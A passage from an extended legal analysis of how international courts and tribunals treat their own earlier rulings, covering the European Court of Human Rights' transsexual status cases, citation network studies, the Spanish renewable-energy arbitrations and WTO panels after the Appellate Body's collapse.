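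In the invented trade treaty, the honey tribunal could have ruled that laboratory work is not part of inspecting, then dismissed the complaint because the exporting country had filed it too late. The importing country would have won the case and had nothing to resist, and the cheese tribunal could later have applied the principle. But the principle would have been obiter dictum, the kind of remark the United States objected to at the WTO, so the technique works only if later judges give such remarks weight.

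This approach also had a mixed record at the European Court of Justice in Luxembourg. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), the first of the great cases, a glue importer won against the Dutch government. In *Van Duyn v. Home Office* (1974), the Court held that individuals could rely on certain directives, European laws addressed to governments, but let Britain refuse entry to a Dutch Scientologist. Although Britain won, Helfer and Slaughter report that the principle met opposition and that the Court retreated somewhat. They also say that the Court used the European Commission's position in major cases to judge how far it could go. The Court became more cautious in the 1990s, after politicians such as the German chancellor Helmut Kohl accused it of overreaching.

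### The margin of appreciation as a warning

The European Court of Human Rights has to apply one list of rights to dozens of countries with different laws and customs. Its main tool for this is the margin of appreciation, the latitude it leaves to national authorities in applying a right. The width of the margin depends partly on how far national laws agree. It is wide when they differ a great deal. It narrows as more countries adopt a reform, and a government that has not adopted it must then give a stronger justification.

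Helfer and Slaughter see this as a system of warnings. A government can tell from reforms elsewhere, and from hints in the Court's judgments, that the Court may eventually rule against one of its laws, though it can keep the law for now. If the judges in the cheese case worked this way, they might let a country charge for its laboratory while most of the treaty's members did the same, then rule against it once nearly all the others had stopped.

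Agreement among national laws is only one consideration. Gerards (2018), a Dutch professor of human rights law, lists others, including the importance of the right to the individual, the seriousness of the interference and the government's purpose. Such considerations sometimes outweigh a clear majority of national laws. In *A, B and C v. Ireland* (2010), the Court accepted that most European countries allowed abortion on broader grounds than Ireland did, but still gave Ireland a wide margin because of the moral questions involved.

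Kleinlein's *The Procedural Approach of the European Court of Human Rights* describes cases in which the judges gave a country more discretion because its parliament had debated the issue seriously. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), they upheld a ban on political advertising on television and radio, partly because Parliament had examined it thoroughly. A government that receives a warning therefore has a reason to study the problem even if it decides to change nothing.

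The Strasbourg system was cautious from the start. Helfer and Slaughter cite a finding that the European Commission of Human Rights, which screened complaints until the late 1990s, rejected 98 percent of petitions in its early years without reaching the merits. One pair of scholars thought this far too many, while another thought the caution had been "essential for the Convention's success". The disagreement is hard to settle because no one can test how a bolder Commission would have fared in the 1950s.

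### From *Rees* to *Goodwin*

Four judgments over sixteen years on the legal status of transsexual people (the Court's term) show how the warnings worked. All four were about the United Kingdom, and the law at issue hardly changed between them.

The first was *Rees v. the United Kingdom* (1986), decided by the European Court of Human Rights. Mark Rees, who was registered at birth as a girl, had lived as a man since the 1970s. The National Health Service had paid for his surgery and his passport called him "Mr.", but officials refused to change his birth certificate. English law still treated him as a woman for purposes such as marriage and pensions. He relied on Article 8 of the Convention, the right to respect for private life, and Article 12, the right to marry.

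The Court found no violation of Article 8, by twelve votes to three. Some countries let people change their legal sex and others did not, so there was "little common ground" and the United Kingdom had a wide margin of appreciation. The English register recorded facts at birth, and the Court would not require the country to replace it with a record of everyone's current status. The judges unanimously rejected the claim under Article 12, which they read as a right to marry someone of the opposite biological sex. But they also said that the need for legal measures should be "kept under review" in light of scientific and social developments, warning the government that it might lose a later case.

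Caroline Cossey, a fashion model registered at birth as a boy, brought the next case after learning that English law would not let her marry a man. The European Court of Human Rights (1990) considered the question of precedent in two stages, first asking whether it could distinguish her case from Rees's. Her lawyer pointed out that Cossey, unlike Rees, had had a partner who wanted to marry her. The Court replied that nothing in the *Rees* judgment had depended on this.

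The Court then asked whether to depart from *Rees*. It said that its earlier judgments did not bind it, but that it usually followed them for the sake of legal certainty and the orderly development of the law. It would depart from one if it found "cogent reasons", for example to keep the Convention in line with changes in society. The WTO's Appellate Body adopted the same phrase eighteen years later. A majority found no such reasons, because national practice still varied as much as in 1986. This time the vote on Article 8 was ten to eight. The majority repeated that the matter should be kept under review, which two of the dissenters called "meagre consolation" for the people concerned.

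Another dissenter, the Dutch judge S.K. Martens, thought a court should overrule itself only if the new rule was clearly better, and he believed that condition was met. He also thought that overruling *Rees* would never be easier, because it was a single judgment and would be much harder to dislodge once confirmed. He was right about this by the standard of jurisprudence constante. The government could not complain that it had relied on *Rees*, because the Court had said in that judgment that it might change its mind.

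Martens and the majority disagreed mainly about how to measure agreement between countries. He counted fourteen member states that recognized a change of sex in some way, compared with the five he thought the Court had assumed in 1986. The majority found that the details, such as the conditions for recognition, varied. Both descriptions were accurate, and a court can nearly always find either agreement or disagreement by framing the question more broadly or more narrowly. Governments therefore can't use the test to predict rulings as reliably as Helfer and Slaughter suggest.

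In 1992 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a transsexual woman in *B. v. France* without overruling its earlier British cases. It distinguished them because French law caused her more serious difficulties in daily life.

In July 1998 the European Court of Human Rights considered the British rules again, in a case brought by two women, Kristina Sheffield and Rachel Horsham. Liberty, a British civil liberties group, submitted a survey of national laws. Seven of the dissenters said it showed that 23 of 37 countries allowed changes to birth certificates and only four expressly prohibited them. The majority replied that those countries had no common approach to the consequences for marriage, parenthood or privacy. It also found that new research on the brain had not settled what causes transsexualism. The court ruled for the government by eleven votes to nine.

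But the warning was sharper than before. The Court observed that the United Kingdom appeared to have done nothing to review its law, despite the Court's statements in 1986 and 1990. The British judge, Sir John Freeland, wrote that he had voted with the majority "after much hesitation and even with some reluctance". He added that continued inaction, together with developments elsewhere, "could well tilt the balance in the other direction".

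The Court restated its general rule on precedent in January 2001, in *Chapman v. the United Kingdom*. A Gypsy woman who lived in a caravan on her own land without planning permission had asked it to depart from a 1996 judgment on similar facts. The Court ruled against her by ten votes to seven. It said that although it was not formally bound by its earlier judgments, it should not depart from them "without good reason", in the interests of legal certainty, foreseeability and equality before the law. It also had to take account of changing conditions and respond to any emerging consensus. This formula has since become standard. Unlike the tests used by the International Court of Justice and the Appellate Body, it gives an emerging consensus as an example of a good reason to depart. The political scientists Yonatan Lupu and Erik Voeten have studied how the Court uses precedent by mapping its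 citations.

The European Court of Human Rights (2002) used that reason eighteen months later in *Christine Goodwin v. the United Kingdom*. Goodwin, a transsexual woman, could not draw her state pension at 60, as other women did, because the authorities treated her as a man. The Court ruled unanimously that the United Kingdom had violated Articles 8 and 12. It quoted the *Chapman* formula and added that the Court could become an obstacle to reform if it failed to adapt. It recalled its three earlier warnings and noted that a government working group's report on the problem in 2000 had led to nothing. The government now had to recognize a change of sex, though it could still choose how.

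The Court said that conditions had changed since *Rees*, which let it abandon three judgments without admitting a mistake. Yet the evidence from Europe had changed surprisingly little. Martens's fourteen countries were about three-fifths of the Council of Europe's members in 1990, and the 23 countries in Liberty's survey were also about three-fifths, because many states had joined in the meantime. Liberty updated its survey for *Goodwin* and found no increase in recognition within Europe since 1998, but more recognition elsewhere. The Court now gave more weight to this international trend than to the lack of a common European approach to the details, in effect accepting the dissenters' framing of the question.

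The judges had also changed, because a new full-time Court replaced the old one in November 1998. Luzius Wildhaber, who had dissented in July 1998, presided in *Goodwin*. Nicolas Bratza, who had argued the government's side in *Rees* and *Cossey*, sat as the British judge and joined the unanimous ruling. It is hard to say how much of the change in the law came from developments in society and how much from the new judges. A government lawyer who had followed the warnings would have expected to lose eventually, but could hardly have predicted from the surveys that this would happen in 2002.

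### The Grand Chamber and the problem of unclear law

All four British cases went to the Court's largest formation by design: the full bench in 1986 and 1990, and a Grand Chamber in 1998 and 2002. A Chamber must now hand over any case in which its ruling might contradict earlier judgments, and since 2021 the parties have been unable to object. A senior legal officer, the Jurisconsult, also checks for inconsistencies. A Chamber that disagrees with *Goodwin* can therefore send the question to judges who have the authority to change the answer, which is a better option than the WTO's stainless steel panel had.

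The Grand Chamber hears few cases, however, and conflicts can develop before one reaches it. Gerards (2012), in *The Prism of Fundamental Rights*, gives an example from social security law. The Convention protects "possessions", and until 1996 the Court treated a welfare benefit as a possession only if it was directly linked to contributions paid into the scheme. In *Gaygusuz v. Austria* (1996), the Court described this link a little more loosely, without a clear explanation. Applicants then brought cases about schemes funded by both contributions and general taxation. Chambers often ruled in their favor by citing *Gaygusuz* and the cases that had followed it, until it was unclear which benefits were protected. In *Stec v. the United Kingdom* (2005), the Grand Chamber resolved this by holding that the protection covered all welfare benefits, including those funded entirely by taxes.

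Gerards thinks there is a general danger in reasoning from case to case, because judges may reach a position they would have rejected if they had seen it coming. She compares a right to a prism because it contains many interests that shade into one another like colors. Each new claim looks only slightly different from the last successful one, so judges who want to be consistent accept it. Investment tribunals moved in a similar way when they let investors import protections from other treaties, with each tribunal citing the one before it.

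Gerards also believes that this gradual expansion of rights lies behind much of the criticism of the Court. If she is right, incrementalism can reduce the acceptance it is supposed to win. The two accounts can be reconciled because they describe different kinds of small steps. In Helfer and Slaughter's account, the Court follows changes in national law, whereas in the social security cases it responded to arguments from applicants' lawyers without national governments having moved first. Gerards proposes that the Court define more sharply what each right covers, and that it check whether national authorities followed a fair procedure before examining the substance of their decision.

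By 2018 Gerards was more sympathetic to case-by-case judging. After analyzing a large body of recent judgments, she concluded that the Court's references to the margin of appreciation were mostly rhetorical, since they seldom affected how strictly it reviewed a case. The Court instead showed restraint by applying its general standards very closely to the facts and considering how much care the national authorities had taken.

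The abortion cases show that a court that moves gradually can stop after any judgment without having to take anything back. In *Tysiąc v. Poland* (2007), doctors had refused an abortion to a woman who feared that pregnancy would damage her eyesight. The Court ruled against Poland because the country had no effective procedure for settling disagreements between a woman and her doctors, and it did not decide whether the Convention includes a right to abortion. In *A, B and C v. Ireland*, the Court went further and held that banning abortions sought for reasons of health or well-being affects private life, but it still declined to recognize a right to abortion. The disadvantage of this approach is that a health ministry in another country had to read several judgments to find out what it was supposed to do.

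Announcing a broad rule at the start does not necessarily make the law clearer. In *Salduz v. Turkey* (2008), the Court held that suspects should normally have access to a lawyer from their first police interrogation. Governments applied this rule in different ways, many new cases followed, and the Grand Chamber had to reformulate the rule in *Ibrahim v. the United Kingdom* (2016). National authorities did at least know from 2008 that they had a problem to address.

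Gerards also finds that politicians usually attack the Court's general standards, such as those on voting rights or life imprisonment, rather than its handling of individual cases. Leniency toward a government on the facts may therefore do little to satisfy the Court's critics, which would weaken the case for restraint. Testing whether restraint reduces resistance requires evidence of how governments respond.

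### The Inter-American Court's direct approach

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has jurisdiction over some twenty Latin American and Caribbean states, has moved much less gradually. *Almonacid Arellano v. Chile* (2006) arose after Chilean courts applied a Pinochet-era amnesty to the 1973 killing of a schoolteacher. The Inter-American Court held that national judges must carry out "conventionality control", which means checking national laws against the American Convention on Human Rights and refusing to apply any that conflict with it. In doing so, they must take account of the Court's interpretations of the Convention as well as its text.

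In a 2013 order in *Gelman v. Uruguay*, the Court said that judges in every state party to the Convention must apply the Court's interpretations of it, even those from cases in which their state was not a party. Under this doctrine, a customs judge in a country not involved in the honey case would have to strike down that country's own laboratory fee. Article 68 of the American Convention, like its European counterpart, obliges states to comply only with judgments in cases to which they are parties.

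The Inter-American Court's difference from Strasbourg is clearest on the subject of the *Rees* cases. In an advisory opinion of November 2017, requested by Costa Rica, the Inter-American Court said that states must let people change the sex on their official documents without requiring surgery, and must also open marriage to same-sex couples. Only a few countries in the region then allowed such marriages. The Court held that a lack of consensus could not justify denying people their rights, whereas the European Court had ruled against Rees mainly because consensus was lacking.

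There are practical reasons for the Inter-American Court's direct approach. It decides far fewer cases than the European Court, so it cannot build up doctrine through hundreds of small rulings and depends on national judges to spread its interpretations. Many of its early cases also involved killings and disappearances, where giving a government time to adjust would make little sense and a margin of appreciation is harder to defend than in cases about birth certificates.

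### Who bears the cost of waiting

Warnings give governments time to prepare, but the people whose rights are at stake have to live under the old law in the meantime. Rees lost in 1986 on a claim much like the one Goodwin won in 2002, when Rees was 59. Judd (2002) reported in *Gender change* that Rees was delighted but "a bit shell-shocked", and that he would have been leaping around if the decision had come when he brought his own case. Cossey had a wedding ceremony in 1989, but the High Court declared the marriage void.

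The objection to moving gradually is about principle as well as hardship. Martens argued that the Court's mission is to protect individuals against the community, and that it fails if it waits until almost every country has adopted a reform. Minorities need an international court most when their own parliament will not help them, and a test based on national laws makes their rights depend on other parliaments. Martens also asked whether legal certainty should ever prevail over a human right. The argument for precedent is weaker in human rights law than in trade law, where the party that loses because of an old ruling is a government that can try to renegotiate the treaty.

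Helfer and Slaughter would reply that a court which loses the cooperation of governments cannot protect anyone. The member states could have limited the Court's powers or ignored its judgments, and future applicants would have suffered. A ruling may also be harder to carry out if it comes before other countries have shown how. By 2002 the United Kingdom could choose among many working systems of legal gender recognition, and Parliament passed the Gender Recognition Act within two years of *Goodwin*.

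This reply has some force, but it fits the British cases imperfectly. The United Kingdom generally complied with the Court's judgments, and there is little reason to think that it would have defied a judgment like *Goodwin* in 1990 or 1998. The warnings also did not lead it to reform its law, since Parliament acted only after the government had lost. They did help in another way, because the government could no longer claim surprise and the judges in *Goodwin* could point to its record of inaction. But that record already existed by 1998, when the Court described it and still ruled for the government.

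The Court could also be gradual about the remedy instead of the right. In *Marckx v. Belgium* (1979), it held that Belgian law discriminated against children born outside marriage. According to the 1998 dissenters, the law in other European countries had changed less on that issue at the time than it later did on transsexual people. To limit the disruption, the Court said that Belgium did not have to reopen inheritances settled before the judgment. The 1998 dissenters similarly would have found a violation but left the United Kingdom a wide choice of how to recognize a change of sex. Sheffield and Horsham would have won their case, and the government would have had time to design a system.

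## Whether tribunals follow earlier rulings, and whether they need an appeal court to do so

People who argue for or against precedent assume that tribunals do follow earlier rulings, but the best-known disputes give conflicting evidence. WTO panels refused to accept the Appellate Body's rulings on zeroing and later gave in, while arbitrators never agreed about Argentina's plea of necessity. Punyakumpol (2019), in *The Evolution and Current Status of De Facto Stare Decisis*, observes that selecting particular cases tends to produce conflicting conclusions. Some researchers have therefore collected large numbers of a court's rulings and recorded which ones cite which. The resulting citation network can reveal patterns that nobody would notice by reading the rulings one at a time.

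### Scoring a ruling by its citations

The simplest way to measure a ruling's influence is to count the later rulings that cite it. But a citation from a carefully researched judgment probably means more than one from a judgment that cites almost nothing. Many of these studies therefore use a method that the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg devised in 1999 for ranking web pages. It gives each ruling an authority score, which is high if well-researched rulings cite it, and a hub score, which is high if it cites authoritative rulings. Each score depends on the other, so a computer has to calculate them in repeated rounds.

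*Precedent in International Courts* (Lupu and Voeten, 2011) illustrates citation networks with five judgments of the European Court of Human Rights on torture and ill-treatment. The oldest is *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), on the interrogation of suspects in Northern Ireland, and the other four all cite it. Three cite *Chahal v. the United Kingdom* (November 1996), on deporting a Sikh activist to India. Two cite *Aksoy v. Turkey* (December 1996), on the torture of a man in police custody. Those two must be the latest, because judges can cite only existing judgments, and each cites all three of the judgments named here.

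In the first round, a judgment's authority score is the number of citations it receives. Its hub score is the sum of the authority scores of the judgments it cites, so *Aksoy*, which cites *Ireland* and *Chahal*, gets 4 + 3 = 7. In the second round, the authority score becomes the sum of the hub scores of the judgments that cite it. Leaving aside any citation between the two latest judgments, the scores are:

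| Judgment | Authority, first round | Hub, first round | Authority, second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ireland* | 4 | 0 | 29 |
| *Chahal* | 3 | 4 | 25 |
| *Aksoy* | 2 | 7 | 18 |
| Each of the two latest | 0 | 9 | 0 |

*Ireland* starts with twice *Aksoy*'s authority but has only about 1.6 times as much after the second round. The gap narrows because both judgments citing *Aksoy* draw on all the earlier ones, whereas one of those citing *Ireland* is *Chahal*, which cites nothing else in the group. The computer rescales the scores and repeats the calculation until they settle. The hub score is more useful than the authority score for studying precedent because it measures how thoroughly judges have tied a new judgment to the existing case law.

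### Legal issue or country in Strasbourg

From 7,319 Strasbourg cases up to 2006, Lupu and Voeten excluded the many that the Court had rated least important and analyzed 2,222, which contained 16,863 citations, or about 7.6 per case. About 16 percent of the decisions had no link to the main cluster, almost the same share as in the US Supreme Court's network. By this rough measure, a court without a rule of binding precedent connects its decisions about as well as one that has had such a rule for two centuries.

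One theory is that the Court cites precedent partly to persuade national judges, who have to apply its judgments at home and whom it cannot command as a supreme court commands lower courts. If so, the Court would choose precedents for their legal issue and not for the country they came from. It would also cite precedent more thoroughly when it had most to gain from persuading national judges.

To test the first expectation, Lupu and Voeten used an algorithm that sorts a network into communities whose members cite one another more than they cite outsiders. Academic articles sorted this way would fall into fields such as economics and physics. They found that the Strasbourg judges' citations followed the legal issues. If the judges had mainly cited earlier cases against the same government, the algorithm would have grouped the cases against Turkey together, and likewise those against Italy.

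For the second, they used a Tobit model, a form of regression for outcomes that cannot fall below some limit, because a hub score cannot fall below zero. They tested whether features of the case and the country predicted the hub score. The country features included national income, democracy, judicial independence and respect for human rights. They also allowed for the likely similarity of cases against the same country, which would otherwise have made the results look more certain than they were. Differences between countries explained little, except that the Court tied its judgments more closely to precedent when the respondent was a common-law country.

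Lupu and Voeten regard their results as strong support for the theory that the Court cites precedent strategically. The British and Irish exception fits this theory, since judges in those countries are used to reading judgments full of case names. But their lawyers are also used to writing pleadings full of case names, so the Court may have been answering the arguments it received, which would produce the same hub score.

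Esmark, Olsen and colleagues (2022), in *Adjudicating national contexts*, objected that an average across all countries could hide large differences between them. They built a network of 48,791 citations from 5,399 cases, using the Court's Chamber judgments of 1998 to 2018 and recording the exact paragraph cited. In the early 2000s, roughly 70 to 80 percent of the citations went to earlier judgments against the same state. By 2016 this had fallen to just over 20 percent. Citation patterns also varied widely between countries. Of all the citations to judgments against Ukraine, 88 percent came from other Ukrainian cases, while for France the figure was 5 percent.

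They then read the paragraphs that the Court had used most often against a single state, and found that about half of them depended on national circumstances. In *Matwiejczuk v. Poland*, for example, a prisoner's envelope was stamped *ocenzurowano* ("censored"), and the Court reasoned that in Polish this meant an official had checked the letter's contents before letting it through. In later cases it presumed that the authorities had opened and read any letter with that stamp. A Bulgarian prisoner whose envelope was marked "checked" lost because the Court did not think the word showed that anyone had inspected the letter inside.

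A more serious example is *Kılıç v. Turkey*, about the murder of a journalist at a pro-Kurdish newspaper. In one paragraph, the Court found that failures of criminal justice in south-east Turkey had let members of the security forces escape accountability. Five later judgments cite that paragraph, all against Turkey. Esmark and colleagues point out that lawyers could have extended the finding to other armed conflicts, but the Court had not done so in the cases they studied.

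Earlier rulings of this kind work as a presumption about a country, which holds until its government shows that things have changed. Judges follow them closely, but the International Law Commission would hardly count them as precedent, because its commentary requires reasoning that can be generalized. Suppose the honey tribunal had found that one country's customs ministry habitually hid laboratory costs in its inspection fees. That finding would help the next exporter to sue the same country, but not the tribunal in the cheese case, which involves another country.

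The two studies seem to contradict each other. The difference in dates cannot explain this, since same-state citation was highest in years that Lupu and Voeten also covered. The choice of cases probably explains more. Lupu and Voeten left out the least important cases, which include many repetitive complaints about the same national problem. Esmark and colleagues kept such cases but left out the Grand Chamber and everything from before the Court's reorganization in 1998, which contain much of the general law. A judgment on Turkish police custody might cite *Ireland v. the United Kingdom* for the law and an earlier Turkish case for the facts, but their network would record only the second citation. It therefore probably exaggerates how far the case law is divided by country, especially in the first few years, when the new Chambers had written few judgments that stated general principles.

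Esmark and colleagues also compared Strasbourg with the US Supreme Court, where cases involving an American state cite earlier cases about the same state only about 5 percent of the time. The figure reached 54 percent in 2000 when they counted only citations to cases involving states. They rejected this second comparison because it ignores most of what the American judges cite. But the first comparison is not quite fair either, because every case in their Strasbourg network has a state as respondent.

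Esmark and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to how the Court works. It sends each case to the section where the respondent state's judge sits, and staff lawyers who know that country's law and language help to prepare it. Each section cites its own judgments more often than expected by chance. Over time the Court's staff adopted more uniform methods, and the Court began to use pilot judgments, in which it deals with one case from a large group and tells the government to fix the underlying problem. Esmark and colleagues also considered whether local rulings had gradually become general ones. Most of the rulings they checked had not, but a few had. For example, the Court first used a passage on conditions in a Russian prison, from *Babushkin v. Russia*, against Russia alone, and later cited it against Poland for a general point about prison conditions.

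### One appeal tribunal and hundreds of temporary ones

Trade and investment law allow a direct comparison between a system with a permanent appeal tribunal and one without. Punyakumpol mapped citations in both, using two main measures. Density is the share of all possible citations that tribunals actually made. Transitivity is how often a ruling also cites the older rulings behind the one it relies on. For example, if a ruling on cheese cites one on honey, and the honey ruling cites an older one on wine, transitivity is higher when the cheese ruling cites the wine ruling too. Tribunals that do this often are probably following a line of cases rather than a single favored ruling.

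Density settled at about 0.2 in the Appellate Body's network and about 0.05 in the investment network. These numbers look low partly because no ruling can cite a later one. The usual formula counts possible citations in both directions, so a network in which every ruling cited all its predecessors would score only 0.5. The average Appellate Body report therefore cited about two-fifths of the earlier reports, and the average award perhaps a tenth of the earlier awards. The Appellate Body also completed more than half of the possible chains. Investment tribunals completed between 30 and 40 percent in their most systematic period, from 2002 to 2007, and tended to cite the same few famous awards.

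The WTO network contains only the Appellate Body's own reports. It shows that the Appellate Body relied on its earlier reports even though no higher court could have reversed it for doing otherwise, so it is not evidence that tribunals need an appeal court to make them follow earlier rulings. Better explanations are that the same seven people discussed every appeal and that they were always interpreting the same agreements.

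The investment cases under the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) support this. NAFTA tribunals were as temporary as any others and had no appeal court. Yet Punyakumpol found that their network was denser than the Appellate Body's for most of its history, and that they completed more of the chains. They had a single treaty to interpret, and a commission of the three governments could issue binding interpretations, as it did in 2001. The network's small size also helped, since a tribunal can cite twenty earlier awards much more easily than four hundred. As the network grew, its density fell toward the WTO's level. Even so, the comparison suggests that a shared treaty can achieve much of what people expect from an appeal court, at least in getting tribunals to read and cite each other.

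Punyakumpol later extended the research in a doctoral thesis covering nearly 150 Appellate Body reports and 400 investment awards and decisions. Punyakumpol told the Geneva Graduate Institute in an interview that both kinds of tribunal tended to cite cases on similar legal issues, but that investment arbitrators, unlike Appellate Body members, also tended to cite colleagues who had cited them. The arbitrators could be exchanging favors, or those with similar views could find each other's awards convincing. Either way, a long string of citations in an award is weaker evidence of independent agreement than it appears, which gives some support to Ten Cate's warning about counting votes.

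The thesis also found that a scattered system needs some event to set off a cluster of similar disputes before precedent can develop, because those disputes give later tribunals rulings to refer to. The Argentine crisis seems to have been such an event. *CMS v. Argentina*, decided in 2005, was among the five most authoritative investment awards in both 2010 and 2015.

Ridi (2019), in *The Shape and Structure of the ‘Usable Past’*, added the International Court of Justice to the comparison and analyzed more than 200,000 citations. He found that international judges were drawing on a wider range of earlier decisions while still citing the established ones. According to Punyakumpol, he also found that the average age of the precedents cited in Appellate Body reports rose steadily. That is weak evidence of lasting authority, because the average would also rise if judges picked reports at random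 from a growing and aging stock.

A study of the ICJ's citation network from 1948 to 2013, described by Carnegie Mellon University, found that a judgment that relied on important earlier rulings was only slightly more likely to be cited itself. The link was far weaker than at the US Supreme Court. The study found the results consistent with the view that precedent is becoming more important at the ICJ, but concluded that the Court is still a long way from a common-law court. These results are a little surprising given the ICJ's firm statements about its settled case law, but the Court hears few cases, on subjects from maritime boundaries to genocide, and often has no close precedent to cite.

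### What a citation cannot show

A citation count is a poor measure of agreement, as the prominence of *CMS* shows. Some tribunals discussed the award's treatment of necessity only to reject it, while others cited the award for its views on fair and equitable treatment. Punyakumpol's network records only whether one ruling cites another, so it does not distinguish approval from criticism. The Investor-State Law Guide, a research database for arbitration lawyers, warns that frequent citation of a passage may indicate disagreement among tribunals.

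Judges can also cite a ruling out of habit. Charlotin's thesis, *“Authorities” in International Dispute Settlement* (2020), considers how often citations are merely ritual and describes express disagreement with a cited authority as rare. If so, many disagreements will not show up in the citation network. Judges may instead distinguish the earlier case on some small point or leave the disagreement unexplained, as the *LG&E* tribunal did with *CMS*.

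A network also cannot show whether judges followed a ruling they thought wrong, which is Ten Cate's test of whether precedent has any force. The clearest evidence is an admission that they did, such as the separate opinion in the eighth zeroing report, but judges do not often admit this. A formal rule of precedent does not guarantee that judges follow earlier rulings, either. Jarrett and colleagues cite the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who argues that the evidence shows the US Supreme Court does not follow its own precedents.

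Tribunals can agree on a principle but disagree about its legal effect, as they have with the principle applied in *Philip Morris v. Australia*. The tobacco company restructured its Australian business so that a Hong Kong affiliate could use an investment treaty to challenge Australia's plain-packaging law. In 2015 the tribunal refused to hear the claim, holding that a company abuses its rights if it restructures to gain a treaty's protection once a dispute is foreseeable. Other tribunals have applied the same principle, but Jarrett and colleagues note that some say an abuse deprives them of jurisdiction, while others say it makes the claim inadmissible. A citation network of these awards would show many citations but not this disagreement.

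Finding out whether tribunals follow each other therefore means looking at what they decide. The ideal test would give the same legal question about the same facts to many separate tribunals, one after another, and Spain came close to providing such a test.

### Some fifty claims against Spain

In 2007 Spain promised renewable electricity producers generous fixed tariffs, which for solar plants would last 25 years before falling to a lower rate. Investors built far more than the government had planned for, and after the financial crisis it could not afford the tariffs. It trimmed them from 2010 and taxed electricity revenue at 7 percent from 2013. In 2013 and 2014 it replaced the tariffs with payments designed to give each plant a "reasonable return" over its lifetime, initially about 7.4 percent before tax. Foreign investors brought about fifty claims, nearly all under the Energy Charter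 Treaty, a multilateral agreement that protects energy investment.

Tribunals almost all agreed about whether they could hear the cases. Most of the investors came from other EU countries, and Spain argued that EU law did not allow EU states to arbitrate with each other's investors. The European Court of Justice made this argument much stronger in 2018, when it ruled against such arbitration under a treaty between two member states, and again in 2021, when it extended the ruling to the Energy Charter Treaty. Tribunals kept rejecting the objection, usually citing a long list of earlier awards that had done the same. The tribunal in *Green Power v. Spain* was the first to accept it, in June 2022, reasoning that EU law applied to the arbitration because its seat was in Stockholm. Tribunals also generally agreed that they could not rule on the 7 percent tax, because the treaty excludes most taxation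 from its protection.

The tribunals agreed much less about what Spain had promised. In *Charanne v. Spain* (January 2016), the first of the awards, a majority held that the 2007 rules had not given investors a right to unchanging tariffs, and rejected the claim. The *Eiser* tribunal ruled the other way in May 2017 and awarded €128 million. It distinguished *Charanne* because that case concerned only the modest changes of 2010, while Eiser challenged the complete replacement of the system. This was a fair distinction. Several tribunals ruled for investors in 2018, and for a time a consistent line seemed to be forming.

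Tribunals then began to disagree about whether Spain had promised investors the tariffs. In November 2018 the *RREEF* tribunal held that investors could mainly expect a reasonable return, not the tariffs themselves, so Spain owed compensation only if its new payments fell short of that return. In December 2019 the tribunal in *Stadtwerke München v. Spain* dismissed a German utility's claim entirely, with one arbitrator dissenting. In February 2020 the majority of the *PV Investors v. Spain* tribunal, chaired by Gabrielle Kaufmann-Kohler, took much the same view as *RREEF* and awarded €91 million. Other tribunals continued to hold that Spain had promised the tariffs.

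Investors won most of the cases that reached the merits, but tribunals disagreed about why, and the reason largely determined how much money investors received. A company with a right to the 2007 tariffs could claim everything it lost when they disappeared, while one with a right only to a reasonable return might have lost little. Kaufmann-Kohler had argued for years that arbitrators should follow a series of consistent cases, but by 2020 there was no such series on which right investors had.

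The agreement on jurisdiction is limited evidence of precedent, because all the tribunals were reading the same clauses of one treaty and might have reached the same answer without knowing of each other's awards. Arbitrators also have an interest in finding that they may hear a case. The Spanish awards do show that tribunals felt free to reject a run of recent decisions on an open-ended standard, even when those decisions concerned the same law, government and treaty. An appeal court could have chosen between the two readings of Spain's promise after the first few awards, but the annulment committees could not. One committee annulled the *Eiser* award in 2020 because an arbitrator had failed to disclose his links to the investor's damages expert. By then other tribunals had relied on *Eiser* for three years, and the committee did not decide whether the award had been right about Spain.

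### WTO panels without an appeal court

The WTO provides the opposite test because it lost its appeal court in December 2019. If panels had followed earlier rulings because they feared reversal, they should have departed from them noticeably more often after that.

*Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) counts 25 panel reports issued from 2020 through 2022. Governments appealed 18 of them to the empty Appellate Body, or "into the void", and the country defending its measure filed 17 of the 18 appeals. The United States made eight of these appeals. A country that wins its defense has no reason to appeal, and a complainant that loses gains nothing from an appeal that nobody will hear, so the system now favors countries defending trade restrictions.

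The members cannot adopt a report while an appeal is pending, so most of the reports that would once have become part of the case law now remain unadopted. The Appellate Body said in 1996 that unadopted reports have no legal status, although a panel may still find their reasoning useful. The Appellate Body's old reports all remain adopted, and nobody can replace them.

WTO panels have continued to use the Appellate Body's earlier rulings. In March 2024, for example, a panel ruled on Malaysia's complaint about EU limits on biofuel made from palm oil. To decide whether the limits discriminated against Malaysian products under the WTO's agreement on technical regulations, the panel used a test that the Appellate Body had devised in 2012. The test is whether the harm to imports stems exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction. Those words are not in the agreement's article on discrimination.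 The Appellate Body had inferred the test largely from the agreement's context and purpose, so a panel that started again from the text could have read the article differently.

Panels have also followed each other. In April 2019, in a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a panel gave the WTO's first full interpretation of the national security exception. It held that a government cannot simply declare that the exception applies, because a panel may check whether there is a war or some other emergency in international relations. Neither side appealed, so the Appellate Body never considered the question. In June 2020 another panel adopted the same framework in a dispute between Qatar and Saudi Arabia over pirated sports broadcasts. In December 2022, in cases about tariffs on steel and aluminum, panels rejected the American argument that governments alone may judge their security needs. The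 United States appealed those reports to the Appellate Body, which had no members to hear the appeals.

No panel outranks another, so fear of reversal cannot explain why the later panels took the same approach as the 2019 one. They may have found its reasoning convincing, or wanted to avoid the criticism that would follow if the WTO gave two answers on such a sensitive subject. The reports may also be consistent partly because the same WTO staff help to write them.

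The test is also imperfect because panels did not always follow the Appellate Body even when appeals were possible. The softwood lumber panel, for example, rejected its approach to zeroing in April 2019. A better test would compare disputes where the parties have agreed to some other form of appeal with those where they have not. If fear of reversal mattered, panels would depart from the Appellate Body more often in the second group. But only three of the 25 reports came from disputes covered by a general commitment to arbitrate appeals, too few to support a conclusion.

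### The interim appeal arrangement

In April 2020, a group of WTO members including the European Union and China set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). They committed to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitration for as long as the Appellate Body cannot hear them. Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. The rules limit them to legal issues that the parties have raised and that must be decided to resolve the dispute, and the members ask them to finish within 90 days. These rules respond to several of the United States' complaints about the Appellate Body.

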